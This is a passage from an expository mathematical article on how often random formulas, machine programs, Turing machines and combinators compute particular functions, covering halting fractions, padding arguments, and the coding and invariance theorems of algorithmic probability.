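Mathematicians have studied formulas with "and" and "or" in much more detail. Write k for the number of variables and L for the number of tips, or leaves, in the smallest formula for a function f. Each leaf carries a variable or its negation. In 1997 Hanno Lefmann and Petr Savický proved that for any fixed k, every function's share tends to a limit as the formulas grow, and that this limit is always greater than zero. They also showed that the limit P(f) depends on L:

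¼ × (1/(8k))^(L+1) ≤ P(f) ≤ (1 + O(1/k)) × e^(−cL/k³),

where c is a positive constant and O(1/k) stands for a correction that shrinks at least as fast as 1/k.

*And/Or trees revisited* (Chauvin, Flajolet and colleagues, 2003) gives another proof and improves k³ to k² in the upper bound. For each function, they list every pair of functions that produces it when joined by "and" or "or". Each list becomes an equation for the number of formulas of every size, as in the one-variable case. Two variables need 16 equations and three need 256, but symmetries reduce these to 4 and 14. For two variables, 42% of large formulas are constant, 27% compute a single variable or its negation, and 30% compute something like "x and not y". Fewer than 0.5% compute XOR or its negation.

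With three variables, "always true" has a share of 0.165. Parity, whose smallest formula has ten leaves, has a share of about 8 × 10^-8. If all 256 functions were equally likely, each would have a share of about 0.004. Lefmann and Savický's lower bound holds for parity but is about half a billion times smaller than the actual share, so for a fixed number of variables the bounds are of little use for estimating the actual shares.

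All these shares come from formulas of one fixed, large size. One can also let chance decide the size. Start at the top and toss a coin. Heads gives a leaf with a random variable or negation, and tails gives a random connective with two branches, each of which continues in the same way. The process stops with probability one, and half of the resulting formulas are single leaves. Gardy and Woods (2005), in *And/or tree probabilities of Boolean functions*, compare the two ways of drawing. For three variables, some of the shares are:

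| Function | Leaves in the smallest formula | Share when a coin decides the size | Share in the limit of large size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 2 | 0.0642 | 0.165 |
| x | 1 | 0.0994 | 0.0314 |
| x and y | 2 | 0.00776 | 0.00995 |
| x and y and z | 3 | 0.00282 | 0.00768 |
| x and (y or z) | 3 | 0.000817 | 0.00211 |
| x XOR y | 4 | 0.0000673 | 0.000192 |

The coin favours single variables because it produces so many single leaves. But large formulas also favour simple functions, even without any preference for small formulas. According to Gardy, the smallest formula for the function drawn has an average of 1.50 leaves with the coin, 2.09 in the limit of large size, and 4.34 if every function is equally likely.

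The size of a function's smallest formula doesn't exactly determine its share. Both "x and y and z" and "x and (y or z)" need three leaves, but the share of "x and y and z" is 3.6 times as large. One reason is that, counting different orders and brackets separately, "x and y and z" has twelve smallest formulas and "x and (y or z)" has four.

Gardy and Woods also derive lower bounds by counting only formulas of an easily recognised form. They start from the smallest formulas for f and keep combining them with each other and with pieces that are obviously always true or always false. When a coin decides the size, these make up most of the formulas that compute x. For three variables, the bound is 0.0892 and the true share is 0.0994. In the limit of large size, the bound is 0.0021 and the true share is 0.0314, so most large formulas that compute x do so in a less obvious way.

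A more precise law appears when the number of variables is large. Kozik (2008), in *Subcritical pattern languages for and/or trees*, shows that for any fixed non-constant function f,

P(f) ≈ B × k^-(L+1),

where B depends on f but not on k. The size of the formulas first goes to infinity and then k does. For "x and y", L is 2, so going from 100 variables to 200 divides the share by about eight.

The exponent can be explained by large formulas that compute f by joining a smallest formula for f, with "and", to a huge formula that is always true. The small part must have the right variable at each of its L leaves, which gives a factor of about 1/k per leaf. A large formula is always true with probability about 1/k, up to a constant, which gives the extra factor. Kozik shows that almost all always-true formulas have the form "x or not x or R", apart from order and brackets, where R can be any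 formula and so makes up the remaining size. The harder half of the proof shows that no other kind of formula makes f much more likely than this.

In bits, the law is that −log₂ P(f) is about (L + 1) × log₂ k. Naming one of k variables takes about log₂ k bits, so this is close to the number of bits needed to write the smallest formula, plus one more variable name for the part that absorbs the rest of the random formula. This agrees with the coding theorem, although formulas are a much weaker language than a universal machine's. The law applies only to a fixed function that uses a few of the variables, so it does not cover functions such as the parity of all k inputs, where L grows with k.

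*The fraction of large random trees representing a given Boolean function* (Fournier, Gardy and colleagues, 2011) finds a similar link between share and complexity when "implies" is the only connective. Changing the definition of size has a larger effect. *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions* (Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues, 2014) allows a connective to join any number of parts and counts connectives as well as leaves. The share then scales as k^-L, where L is the smallest size under this definition. The constant functions keep a fixed share however many variables there are, because a leaf has 2k possible labels and a connective has far fewer, so with more variables, formulas with many leaves outnumber the others. A typical large formula then has around √k leaves directly under the root. With that many, some variable and its negation are quite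 likely to both be among them, which makes the whole formula constant.

### Why leaves near the root decide the matter

A plateau exists because the top of a large random formula looks much the same whatever the formula's total size. In a binary tree drawn uniformly from all those with a given large number of leaves, one of the two branches at the root is a single leaf about half the time. One branch is nearly always small and the other contains almost all the remaining leaves, and the larger branch splits in the same way. *And/Or trees* (Broutin and Mailler, 2018) describes the limiting tree as an infinite chain, called the spine, with a small random tree hanging from each point. For uniformly drawn binary trees, these small trees are the ones the coin process grows.

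The parts near the top determine the answer for every input. Suppose the root joins x to the rest of the formula by "and". Whenever x is false, the whole formula is false, whatever the rest computes. Suppose that further down the spine, another small part also computes x, and "or" joins it to everything below. Whenever x is true, the formula from that point down is true, whatever lies below. So nothing below the second x can affect the answer. Broutin and Mailler prove that a pair like this, with any function in place of x, occurs after finitely many steps with probability one. Everything below the pair is dead code, and a larger formula mostly has more dead code.

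For one variable, this picture gives the limit in the first table with a little algebra. First let a coin decide the size. Write a for the chance that the formula is always true and b for the chance that it computes x. By symmetry, "always false" also has chance a and "not x" has chance b, so a + b = 1/2. The coin must choose a connective for the formula to be always true. Averaging over "and" and "or", the chance of success is then a + b², so

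a = ½(a + b²), which gives a = b².

Together with a + b = 1/2, this gives b = (√3 − 1)/2, about 0.366, and a is about 0.134. Now take a very large formula, with A and B for the corresponding chances. It joins one small part, with chances a and b, to a large part that again has chances A and B. The rules for "and" and "or" give

A = ½(a + A + 2bB), which gives A = a + 2bB.

Since A + B = 1/2, it follows that A = 1/(2√3), which is 0.2887. Neither equation contains the size of the formula.

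The calculation relies on small parts near the root, so it fails for tree shapes that don't have them. One example is the random search tree, which programmers use to keep numbers in order. The first number to arrive goes at the root, smaller numbers go into the left branch and larger ones into the right, and the same rule applies within each branch. If n numbers arrive in random order, every way of dividing the remaining n − 1 between the two branches is equally likely. The chance that one of the root's branches is a bare leaf is therefore only 2/n, instead of about one half. Even the leaf closest to the root is typically about 0.37 × ln n levels down, so it gets further away as the tree grows.

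If we label such a tree at random with connectives and variables, the chances of getting "always true" and "always false" each tend to 1/2 as n grows, and the chance of getting any other function tends to zero. Brigitte Chauvin and colleagues proved this for random search trees. Broutin and Mailler showed that, in general, it happens exactly when the distance from the root to the nearest leaf grows without limit. For random shapes, this means the chance of finding a leaf within any fixed distance of the root must tend to zero.

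Full trees with one variable show how the collapse happens. Let d be the chance that a full tree of some depth computes x or not x, rather than a constant. A tree one level deeper joins two of these, say by "and". The result is not constant if one part is always true and the other is not constant, which has chance d(1 − d), or if both parts compute x or both compute not x, which has chance d²/2. The calculation for "or" is the same. The new chance is therefore

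d(1 − d) + d²/2 = d − d²/2,

which is always smaller than d. A single leaf has d = 1. One level of connectives brings this to 0.5, two levels to 0.375 and ten levels to 0.14. A full tree of 20 levels has about a million leaves, and d is 0.08. After 100 levels it is below 0.02. In uniformly drawn trees, by contrast, the share of formulas that compute x or not x settles at 0.42 and stays there.

With more variables, Broutin and Mailler compare the formula's answers on two different inputs. If every leaf is at least σ levels from the root, the chance that the two answers differ is at most 4/σ once σ is large enough. There are fewer than 2^(2k) pairs of inputs, so the chance that the formula is not constant is at most 2^(2k+2)/σ, which goes to zero as σ grows. Now suppose there is a leaf σ levels down. For each connective on the path from that leaf to the root, at least one of the two choices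 lets the leaf's variable continue to affect the answer. With probability at least 2^-σ, every connective on the path does this, and the formula is not constant. So if a leaf stays within a fixed distance of the root as the formula grows, the chance that the formula is not constant does not go to zero.

The full trees in Langdon and Poli's experiments should also collapse, since NAND and NOR only reverse the answers of AND and OR, which doesn't change the calculation. But the decline is very slow. The largest full trees they plotted had 4,095 symbols, or 11 levels of operations. At that depth, one more level reduces d by only about 6% in the one-variable case, so a sampled curve could easily look flat. Random search trees collapse even more slowly. In the one-variable case, the share of trees with n leaves that compute a non-constant function is roughly 2/(2.6 + ln n), which is still about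 12% at a million leaves.

XOR can prevent the collapse of full trees. If each of two parts has chance d of being non-constant, joining them by XOR gives a non-constant function when exactly one of them is non-constant, which has chance 2d(1 − d). If AND, OR, NAND, NOR and XOR are equally likely, d becomes 1.2d − 0.8d² at each new level and settles at 1/4 instead of zero. The condition of Broutin and Mailler is therefore specific to connectives like AND and OR, where one part can fix the output regardless of the other.

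With "and" and "or" themselves, the functions collapse to constants only if the trees have rather special shapes. Broutin and Mailler study a family called alpha trees, which grow by adding one leaf at a time at a randomly chosen edge. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the choice favours internal edges over those that end in a leaf. Setting α = 0 gives a random search tree, and α = 1/2 gives a uniformly drawn binary tree. The functions collapse to constants only at α = 0. For every larger α, each function has a positive share in the limit for all large enough k, and that share follows Kozik's law k^-(L+1). The law also holds for a wide class of trees whose branching points can have more than two branches.

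## What changes when programs can run forever?

Formulas and straight-line programs always give an answer, so at every size the shares of all functions add up to one. Most programming languages also allow loops, and a program that loops forever gives no answer. A function's share at a given program length therefore can't exceed the halting fraction, which is the fraction of programs of that length that stop. If the halting fraction falls to zero as programs get longer, so does every function's share, and there is no plateau like the one for and/or formulas.

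### A small computer with jumps

Langdon and Poli (2005), in *On Turing complete T7 and MISC F-4 program fitness landscapes*, designed a small computer called T7 to study programs that can run forever. *GP Theory and its Applications* lists its instructions as an addition, four that copy data, a jump to another place in the program, and a jump that happens only under a certain condition. With enough memory, it could carry out any computation. It has no stop instruction, so a program ends only by running past its last line. In both experiments and mathematical analysis, the fraction of programs that halted dropped to zero as the programs got bigger. Langdon and Poli (2006), in *The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures*, then simulated a T7 with limited memory and confirmed that at most a vanishingly small fraction of its programs are usable solutions.

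In *Efficient Markov chain model of machine code program execution and halting*, Poli and Langdon (2006) built a model that fits the simulations and can handle programs with millions of instructions. For programs of N instructions, the fraction that halt is of order 1/√N, and those that halt execute about √N instructions.

A simplified version of the argument gives the same rate. Suppose the machine usually goes on to the next instruction but sometimes jumps to a random place in the program. After t steps it has executed at most t of the N instructions, so a jump has about a t/N chance of landing on one it has already executed. Assume that the program then repeats itself forever. This slightly underestimates the chance of halting, because the contents of memory may have changed and a conditional jump may go the other way the second time. The first repeat comes after about √N steps, for the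 same reason that a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday. At each step before that, the program has about a 1/N chance of running off the end, so its total chance of halting is about 1/√N.

The number of halting programs still grows with program length, because each extra instruction multiplies the total number of programs by at least seven, while the fraction that halt only halves when the length quadruples. Between 100 and 400 instructions, the number of halting programs increases by a factor of more than 10^253.

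Padding fails on T7 because nothing separates a short program from the text around it. If random instructions follow a program that works by running to its end, the machine continues into them, and they may overwrite the answer or jump back into the middle of the original program. A jump from the end of the short program to the last line of the whole text would prevent this, but if a jump can lead to any of N places, a random one has only a 1/N chance of leading to the right place. A short program with a loop needs a second correct jump, which multiplies the chance by another 1/N.

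These losses are small compared with the effect of complexity. Increasing a program's length from a thousand instructions to a million divides 1/√N by about 32, a loss of about five bits, and 1/N by a thousand, a loss of about ten bits. A function that needs a thousand bits of specific code is improbable mainly because of that requirement.

Halting programs also run for longer as N grows, while the memory stays the same size. As in straight-line programs, overwriting gradually erases the input, so long runs tend to give constant answers. Functions that depend on the input must then come mainly from runs that stop early. In the simplified model, the chance of stopping within any fixed number of steps falls as 1/N, which is faster than the halting fraction falls. The halting fraction is therefore only an upper limit on a function's share, and the actual share may be much smaller.

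### Turing machines of every size

A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing 0s and 1s. The machine is always in one of n states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a rule specifies either what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, or that the machine halts. The program's size is its number of states.

Researchers can run every machine that has only a few states. *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) gives results for all 7,529,536 machines with three states. Of these, 2,146,912 (28.5%) halt, and they print 126 different strings, none longer than six digits. Half of the halting machines stop at the first step, and 96% stop within the first four.

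We can calculate how many machines of any size halt at the first or second step, because these counts follow from the rules. A rule can write either symbol and halt, which gives two options. Otherwise it writes a symbol, moves left or right and enters any of the n states, which gives 4n more. A machine has 2n rules, so there are (4n + 2)^(2n) machines. On a blank tape, a machine halts at the first step if the first rule it applies is one of the two that halt. To halt at the second step, it must first enter a different state, because otherwise it would read another blank cell and apply the same rule forever.

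| States | Machines | Halt at the first step | Halt at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 7,529,536 | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| 4 | about 11 billion | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| 5 | about 27 trillion | 9.1% | 6.6% |

The figures for three states match the exhaustive run exactly. The share of n-state machines that halt at the first step is 1/(2n + 1), which falls towards zero as n grows. Adding unused states is a form of padding, but each rule can then lead to more states, so a random rule is less likely to be the right one.

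Even among machines that halt, the share that stop at once shrinks towards zero as the number of states, n, grows. This is because, on a tape that is endless in both directions, a machine with many states takes about √n steps before it returns to a state it has already visited, and its chance of halting before then is of order 1/√n, as on T7.

The shape of the tape matters too. *Program-Size Versus Time Complexity, Speed-Up and Slowdown Phenomena in Small Turing Machines* (2011) describes two-state machines that run on a tape with one end and stop when the head falls off that end. Across all these machines and inputs from 0 to 20, more than 63% of runs stopped within 50 steps, and few stopped later.

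In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) proved that when the number of states is large, the head of almost every machine falls off a tape that has an end on one side. As long as a machine keeps entering new states, each rule it meets is a fresh random draw, so the head is equally likely to move left or right. George Pólya had shown that such a random walk falls off the edge with probability one. A machine with enough states almost certainly does so before it returns to an old state or halts. The fraction of machines that halt therefore tends to one if falling off counts as halting, and to zero if it doesn't.

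Suppose it does count, and take the cells the head has visited as the output. Each output's share then settles at a positive constant. The random walk visits exactly d cells with probability 1/(d(d + 1)), and the bits it leaves in them are random, so every string of d bits has a limiting share of

2^-d / (d(d + 1)).

For a ten-bit string, the share is about 1 in 113,000, whether the string is ten 1s or has no pattern. The share no longer depends on the size of the machine, and the only property of the output that affects it is length. So the share can stay constant as the machine grows without favouring simple outputs, as the reversible machines in the previous section also show.

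The proof does not cover tapes that are endless in both directions. For these, Hamkins and Miasnikov could decide halting only for a smaller group, the about 13.5% of large machines that can never halt because none of their rules leads to the halt state.

### Lambda terms and combinators

The lambda calculus, the basis of functional programming, has neither a tape nor jumps. Its programs are terms built from variables, functions and applications of one term to another. The term λx.t is the function that takes x and returns t. Running a program means repeatedly replacing terms of the form (λx.t)u with t, where u takes the place of x. A term that allows no more replacements is in normal form and is the program's output.

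David, Grygiel and colleagues (2009), in *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing*, proved that almost every large term reaches a normal form, whatever the order of the replacements. The fraction of terms that halt therefore tends to one as terms grow, but the share that produces any particular output goes to zero. David and colleagues also proved that almost every large term starts with a row of λs, which gets longer without limit as terms grow. No replacement can remove a λ from the front of the whole term, so the output starts with at least as many. Any particular output has a fixed number of λs at the front, so almost no sufficiently large terms produce it.

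They found the opposite for combinators, which have no variables. All combinators in their version are built from three basic ones, with the rules

I u → u, K u v → u, and S u v w → u w (v w).

A large random combinator almost certainly contains any given combinator, such as S I I (S I I), which turns back into itself after a few steps. Almost every large combinator therefore allows an endless sequence of steps.

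But a program that contains an endless loop can still finish if the machine never runs the loop. K takes two arguments and discards the second, so K p R becomes p even if R would run forever. In *On the likelihood of normalisation in combinatory logic*, Bendkowski, Grygiel and Zaionc (2016) proved that at least 34% of large combinators made from S and K can reach a normal form if the steps are taken in a suitable order. Their experiments suggest that the true figure is about 85%.

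K also makes padding possible, because K p R reduces to p whatever R is. If a combinator's size is its number of applications, each extra application multiplies the number of combinators by nearly eight. If p has a applications, K p R has a + 2 more than R. The share of large combinators of the form K p R therefore tends to 8^-(a+2). For p = S, this limit is 1/64. So every output keeps a minimum share as programs get larger, even though almost every program contains an endless loop.

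The way size is measured explains much of the contrast. David and colleagues count variables as having size zero. A variable inside a hundred λs can refer to any of them without adding to the term's size, so terms with many λs greatly outnumber the rest. Bendkowski and colleagues point out that the result reverses in another notation, where each variable is a number identifying the λ it belongs to. In that notation, almost all large lambda terms allow an endless sequence of steps, which means they are not strongly normalizing. Translating between lambda terms and combinators preserves whether a term is strongly normalizing but not its size. A lambda term of size n can become a combinator of size around 3^n, so "a random program of size n" means something very different in each language.

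### Optimal machines and late stops

On optimal machines, whose shortest programs are nearly as short as any other machine's, the fraction of programs that halt cannot fall to zero as the limit on program size grows. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of numbers a computer can generate, the fraction of programs of up to N bits that halt differs from the sequence's Nth number by at least some fixed amount once N is large enough. This rules out a fall to zero because a computer can generate the sequence 0, 0, 0 and so on.

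The proof uses H, the number of programs of up to N bits that halt. Anyone who knows N and H can run all these programs in parallel until H of them have stopped. The rest will never stop, so the list of outputs is complete, and one can find a string that none of the programs prints. If H had a description much shorter than N bits, that description would give a program of under N bits that prints this string, which is a contradiction. If a computable sequence predicted the halting fraction to within 2^-d, one could describe H with about N − d bits for the remaining error, plus a few bits for d. This is too short if d is large, so the prediction can only be so accurate.

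It follows that the halting fraction does not converge. A computable sequence can come close to every number between 0 and 1 infinitely often, so it would keep coming close to any limit the fraction had.

A halting fraction that stays above zero doesn't guarantee constant shares either. This theorem also applies to the optimal machine described earlier, on which no two programs of the same length print the same output. Many of its programs halt, but each output's share of the programs of length N is at most 2^-N.

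A time limit prevents endless loops, but it can also cut off programs that would eventually halt. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* illustrates this with an invented machine that has eight 3-bit programs. Six of them eventually halt, but only three do so within eight steps, so a limit of eight steps would miss half of the programs that halt. The paper also gives a way to compute, for any chosen k, a time after which a program that is still running has less than a 2^-k chance of ever halting. This method assumes that halting times follow a computable probability distribution, which gives very late times little weight.

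Bienvenu and colleagues do not make this assumption, and their results imply that late stops are not rare on an optimal machine. For any computable time limit, however fast it grows with N, a positive fraction of all programs halt after it. The two results are compatible because the first averages over an assumed distribution of times, while the second counts programs.

### Languages in which length stops mattering

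A function's share of tapes does not fall as tapes get longer if each program marks its own end and the machine never runs the rest of the tape as code. This holds whatever fraction of tapes halt, because the padding argument counts only the tapes that begin with a short program for the function. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2014) describes file formats that work this way, with the program first and data after it.

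A stop instruction would give T7 part of this protection. A short program without jumps, followed by "stop", works regardless of what comes after it. A program with a loop would also need jumps whose chance of hitting the right target doesn't fall as N grows, such as jumps of at most ten lines.

Dead code can also come first, if the machine is certain to skip it. Valmari calls a language frequent if, for every program, at least some fixed share of the programs of each large enough size compute the same thing. One example is BF, a minimal language with eight one-character commands, including the square brackets that open and close a loop. The machine skips a loop if the current memory cell is zero, and all cells start at zero. So if p is a program of a characters and R is any text with matching brackets, [R]p computes the same thing as p. No jump in p can land in R, because each bracket leads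 only to its partner. The number of BF programs grows nearly eightfold with each added character, so the share of programs of the form [R]p tends to 8^-(a+2) as length increases. For a five-character p, that is about one in two million.

Small changes to a language can destroy this property. Valmari imagines SpaciousC++, which runs a text as ordinary C++ if the first half consists of spaces and otherwise halts at once. Every C++ program has an equivalent in SpaciousC++, but almost every random program halts at once. The share that does anything else falls exponentially with length, because half of the text has to be spaces. For C++ itself, Valmari finds it surprisingly difficult to establish even a weaker condition, in which the programs need only halt on the same inputs.

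A time limit can also make the shares settle as N grows, if whatever is in memory when time runs out counts as the answer. If a machine reads its program from left to right, one bit per step, it reads at most t bits in t steps, so the shares don't change beyond N = t. On a machine with random jumps, once N is much larger than t², nearly all programs run no instruction twice in the first t steps, and the shares approach a limit. But if only programs that stop by themselves within the time limit are accepted, their share on a machine like T7 still falls as 1/N.

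In 2016 Agapitos, O'Neill and colleagues tested random recursive programs, which can call themselves, and limited them to 10,000 calls. The distribution of errors was roughly independent of program size for most tasks, but for two of them, even parity and a task called Nth, it did not converge.

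## Does a high probability always mean a short program?

A function can be likely because one short program computes it, or because a huge number of long programs do. By the coding theorem, a finite output that has many long programs also has a short one, up to a constant. But many programs accept inputs of any size, and a function with infinitely many inputs isn't a finite output. How strongly a high probability implies a short program for such a function depends on whether it has an answer for every input.

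### Adding up all the programs

Nate Soares objects, in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, to measuring a function's complexity by its shortest program alone. Soares's alternative, which the rest of this section calls summed complexity, adds up the weights of all the programs and converts the total back into bits:

summed complexity of f = −log₂ (the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that compute f).

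If only one program computes f, the negative base-2 logarithm of f's probability is that program's length. Two 17-bit programs have the same total probability as one 16-bit program, and 256 programs of equal length have the same total probability as one program eight bits shorter.

The two measures can disagree about which prediction is simpler. Suppose the only programs that fit the data are one 4-bit program that gives 0 as the next symbol and three 5-bit programs that give 1. The total weight is 1/16, or 2/32, for 0 and 3/32 for 1. Solomonoff's method therefore gives 1 a probability of 60%, although the shortest program gives 0. The summed complexity is 4 bits for 0 and about 3.4 bits for 1. So Solomonoff's method doesn't always favour the prediction of the shortest program that fits the data.

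Soares's main argument is about arbitrary conventions. A program that draws a three-dimensional scene has to choose an origin and directions for the axes. If stating these choices takes 30 bits, the program is 30 bits longer, but there are 2^30 such programs, one for each choice, that all draw the same scene. Their combined weight equals that of one program without the extra 30 bits. Physics has many such conventions. The laws of relativity hold wherever one puts the origin and whichever steadily moving object one treats as at rest. Gauge theories, which describe the electromagnetic and nuclear forces, need a further arbitrary choice at every point of space and time. Soares concludes that our laws of physics are simpler by the summed measure than by the shortest program, and takes this as evidence for the summed measure.

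However, a program can usually settle an arbitrary choice in a few bits, however many options there are, for example by putting the origin at zero or using the same value everywhere. If 2^30 programs are equivalent, there is reason to expect that one of them has a much shorter version, and the coding theorem guarantees this for finite outputs. Readers of the post made this argument, and Soares accepted that for a finite string the two measures differ by at most a constant that depends only on the language. But Soares answered that even a constant of 10 bits would allow a cluster of long programs to weigh 1,024 times as much as the shortest program, and that our universe might be close to that limit. The 10 bits are only an illustration, and the argument gives no way to measure the actual ratio.

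### Functions that answer every input

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* defines the complexity of a function as the smallest K(i), where i is the number of a machine that computes the function. A string x then counts as a function whose value at input 0 is x.

Leon Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, objects that the reply to Soares works for strings but not for functions in general. The procedure that proves the coding theorem adds a program's weight to the total for x as soon as the program halts with output x. That takes one check for a string, but the checks never end for a function with infinitely many inputs, because a program may give a million correct answers and then a wrong one, or run forever on the next input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell from a program's text whether it computes a given function. The procedure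 would therefore have to count programs that later turn out to be wrong, and it can't take back a codeword it has reserved. Lang expects the constant bound to fail for functions unless there is an entirely different proof.

The objection doesn't apply when there are finitely many inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 24,576 bits, so a yes-or-no function of such images has a finite table of answers. The procedure can run each program on every possible image and add the program's weight once all the runs have halted. The coding theorem then holds, with at most a few extra bits to state the size of the input. The short program it provides may be too slow to use in practice, because it may have to run a vast number of other programs on all 2^24,576 images.

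For functions with infinitely many inputs, the closest results concern machines that print their output bit by bit and never erase anything. Let M(x) be the probability that such a machine's output begins with the string x when its input comes from coin flips. Levin conjectured that the shortest program whose output begins with x has −log₂ M(x) bits, up to a constant. Péter Gács disproved this in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983). For infinitely many strings, the shortest program exceeds that length by more than a version of the inverse Ackermann function of the string's length, which grows without limit but extremely slowly. Day (2009), in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability*, raised this lower bound to the order of the logarithm of the logarithm of the string's length. For a string of a million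 bits, the double logarithm is about 4.3.

By a theorem in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the gap is at most the number of bits needed to describe −log₂ M(x), rounded to a whole number, plus a constant. For a string of a million bits, that description takes about 29 bits, so the gap is small compared with the string's length.

A similar limit holds for whole functions. Let f be a function that answers yes or no for every whole number, and suppose a random program computes f with probability above 2^-k. Call a finite list of answers heavy if a random program's answers for inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on begin with that list with probability above 2^-k. No program's answers can begin with two lists that contradict each other, so there can't be 2^k heavy lists that all contradict one another.

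A procedure given k can find the heavy lists one at a time, because each is finite. The lists form a tree, which splits wherever two lists have different answers for the same input. The procedure keeps a numbered marker at the tip of every branch. If a branch gets longer, its marker moves to the new tip, and if a new branch splits off lower down, the procedure puts a new marker at that branch's tip. The number of tips never falls and never reaches 2^k, so fewer than 2^k markers are enough. Every list that agrees with f is heavy, so the branch for f grows forever. It can lose its marker to another branch only finitely many times, because each loss uses up a new marker, so eventually one marker stays on the branch for f.

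A program for f therefore needs to contain only k and the marker's number, which takes k bits. Its length is about k + log₂ k + 2 log₂ log₂ k bits, plus a constant. So a likely function that is defined on every input must have a fairly short program, even though the usual proof of the coding theorem fails for such functions. This argument doesn't settle whether the logarithmic terms are necessary. One reply to Lang suggests that Gács's disproof can be adapted to functions, but the reply's author had not checked this carefully.

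### Functions that leave some inputs unanswered

Some programs answer certain inputs and run forever on others, so a list of answers in order would get stuck at the first missing one. Running the program on all inputs in parallel avoids this, because each pair of input and answer can be written down as it arrives. The function is then a set of pairs that a machine enumerates, meaning that it prints the members one by one, in any order, with no signal after the last. A program that enumerates the pairs can also compute the function, by waiting for the pair that begins with the given input.

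Claude Shannon and three colleagues proved in the 1950s that if a machine with random input enumerates a set with any positive probability, then some ordinary program enumerates it too. Their proof doesn't limit the length of that program. In 1977, Robert Solovay proved that if the probability is R, a program of at most about 3 × log₂(1/R) bits can enumerate the set. Later work reduced the factor from 3 to 2 for finite sets, and Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov proved in *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (2023) that 2 is enough for all sets. The best possible factor is between 1 and 2, but its exact value is unknown.

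The table gives the upper limits for a probability of 2^-1000, without the constants.

| What the random program must do | Upper limit on the length of the shortest program |
|---|---|
| Print a given finite output | 1,000 bits |
| Compute a function that answers every input | 1,017 bits |
| Enumerate a set, or compute a function that leaves some inputs unanswered | about 2,000 bits |

Sets are harder because they can merge as they grow. The sets {1} and {2} can both grow into {1, 2}, whereas two lists of answers that contradict each other can never become the same list. Shekhovtsov and colleagues explain the difficulty with a game in which ants stand for random inputs and cats for short programs. All the pieces start at the empty set and can move only from a set to a larger one. Bob moves the ants, in portions of any size. Alice moves the cats, and after each of her moves she must have a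 cat at every set that holds at least a fraction ε of the ants.

Bob can spread the ants over 1/ε different sets at once, so Alice needs at least 1/ε cats. That number isn't always enough, since Bob can beat four cats when ε is 1/4. Ants from {1} and {2} can gather at {1, 2}, so Bob can crowd new sets with the same ants, but a cat that has moved to a larger set can't come back. Alice can win with some constant multiple of 1/ε² cats. Numbering 1/ε cats takes log₂(1/ε) bits, and numbering 1/ε² cats takes twice as many, which gives the factors 1 and 2. A computable winning strategy for Alice with a constant multiple of 1/ε cats would bring the factor down to 1.

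If the factor is greater than 1, some sets are much more probable than their shortest program accounts for. With a factor of 2, a set could have a probability of about 2^-1000 even though its shortest program contributes only 2^-2000. Nobody has proved that such sets exist, but they are the main case in which a very large number of long programs might make something likely when no comparably short program computes it.

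### The choice of machine

All these lengths refer to one fixed universal machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes the complexity of every output by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol therefore goes to zero as sequences get longer. Sterkenburg warns that the theorem is still weaker than it sounds, because for any given sequence we can choose two machines that make the difference as large as we like.

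For example, let x be a string of a hundred 1s and y a patternless string of the same length. We can alter a universal machine so that it prints y whenever it would have printed x, and vice versa. The altered machine is still universal, but now y has the short program and x doesn't. A program that translates between the two machines has to contain y, so it takes about a hundred bits or more.

A constant of 100 bits changes a probability by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. A function that comes up once in a thousand draws on one machine might come up once in 10^33 draws on the other. But the constant doesn't depend on N, so it doesn't affect the padding argument.

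Enough data can make up for an unfavourable machine. Suppose a predictor's loss is −log₂ q bits each time it gives probability q to the symbol that comes next. Sterkenburg shows that if a predictor averages over many rules with fixed starting weights, its total loss is at most −log₂ w bits more than that of a rule with weight w. If an unfavourable machine divides the best rule's weight by 2^100, this limit therefore rises by 100 bits. Over 100,000 yes-or-no predictions, the increase is a thousandth of a bit per prediction. Over 50 predictions, a limit above 100 bits is uninformative, because giving both answers a probability of one half leads to a total loss of only 50 bits.

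The invariance theorem applies to outputs. It doesn't apply to summed weights of hypotheses, as Lang shows with an argument from Cole Wyeth. In this setting, a hypothesis is a rule that gives a probability to every sequence, and a machine expresses such a rule by turning coin flips into a sequence. In the notation of *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011), a universal machine U reads a code I(i) and then imitates machine number i on the rest of the input:

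U(I(i)p) = T_i(p).

The weight w of a hypothesis is the chance that a stream of coin flips begins with one of its codes. It equals the sum of 2^-|I(i)| over every i whose machine expresses the hypothesis.

Wyeth's argument constructs a second universal machine on which small weights become much smaller. One way to get this effect is to require every code twice:

U′(I(i)I(i)p) = T_i(p), with no output for any other kind of input.

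Each term 2^-|I(i)| in the sum becomes 2^(-2|I(i)|), so a weight w becomes at most w². A weight of 2^-100 shrinks by a factor of at least 2^100, and a weight of 2^-1000 by at least 2^1000, so no single constant factor can bound the change for every weight.

The two machines' predictions still agree up to a constant factor. U is one of the machines that U′ can imitate, say number j. An input to U′ that begins with I(j) twice can continue with any program for U, which adds a fixed 2|I(j)| bits to the program's length. The probability that the separate hypotheses lose under U′ goes to hypothesis j, which is a mixture of them all. One reader told Lang that weights are only notation if they don't affect predictions. Lang replied that the weights don't change the prediction errors but do change the bound one can prove on them.

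A different definition gives hypothesis number i the weight 2^-K(i), which does stay the same up to a constant factor when the machine that defines K changes. But many other weights would lead to the same predictions, again up to a constant, so Lang considers this definition somewhat arbitrary.

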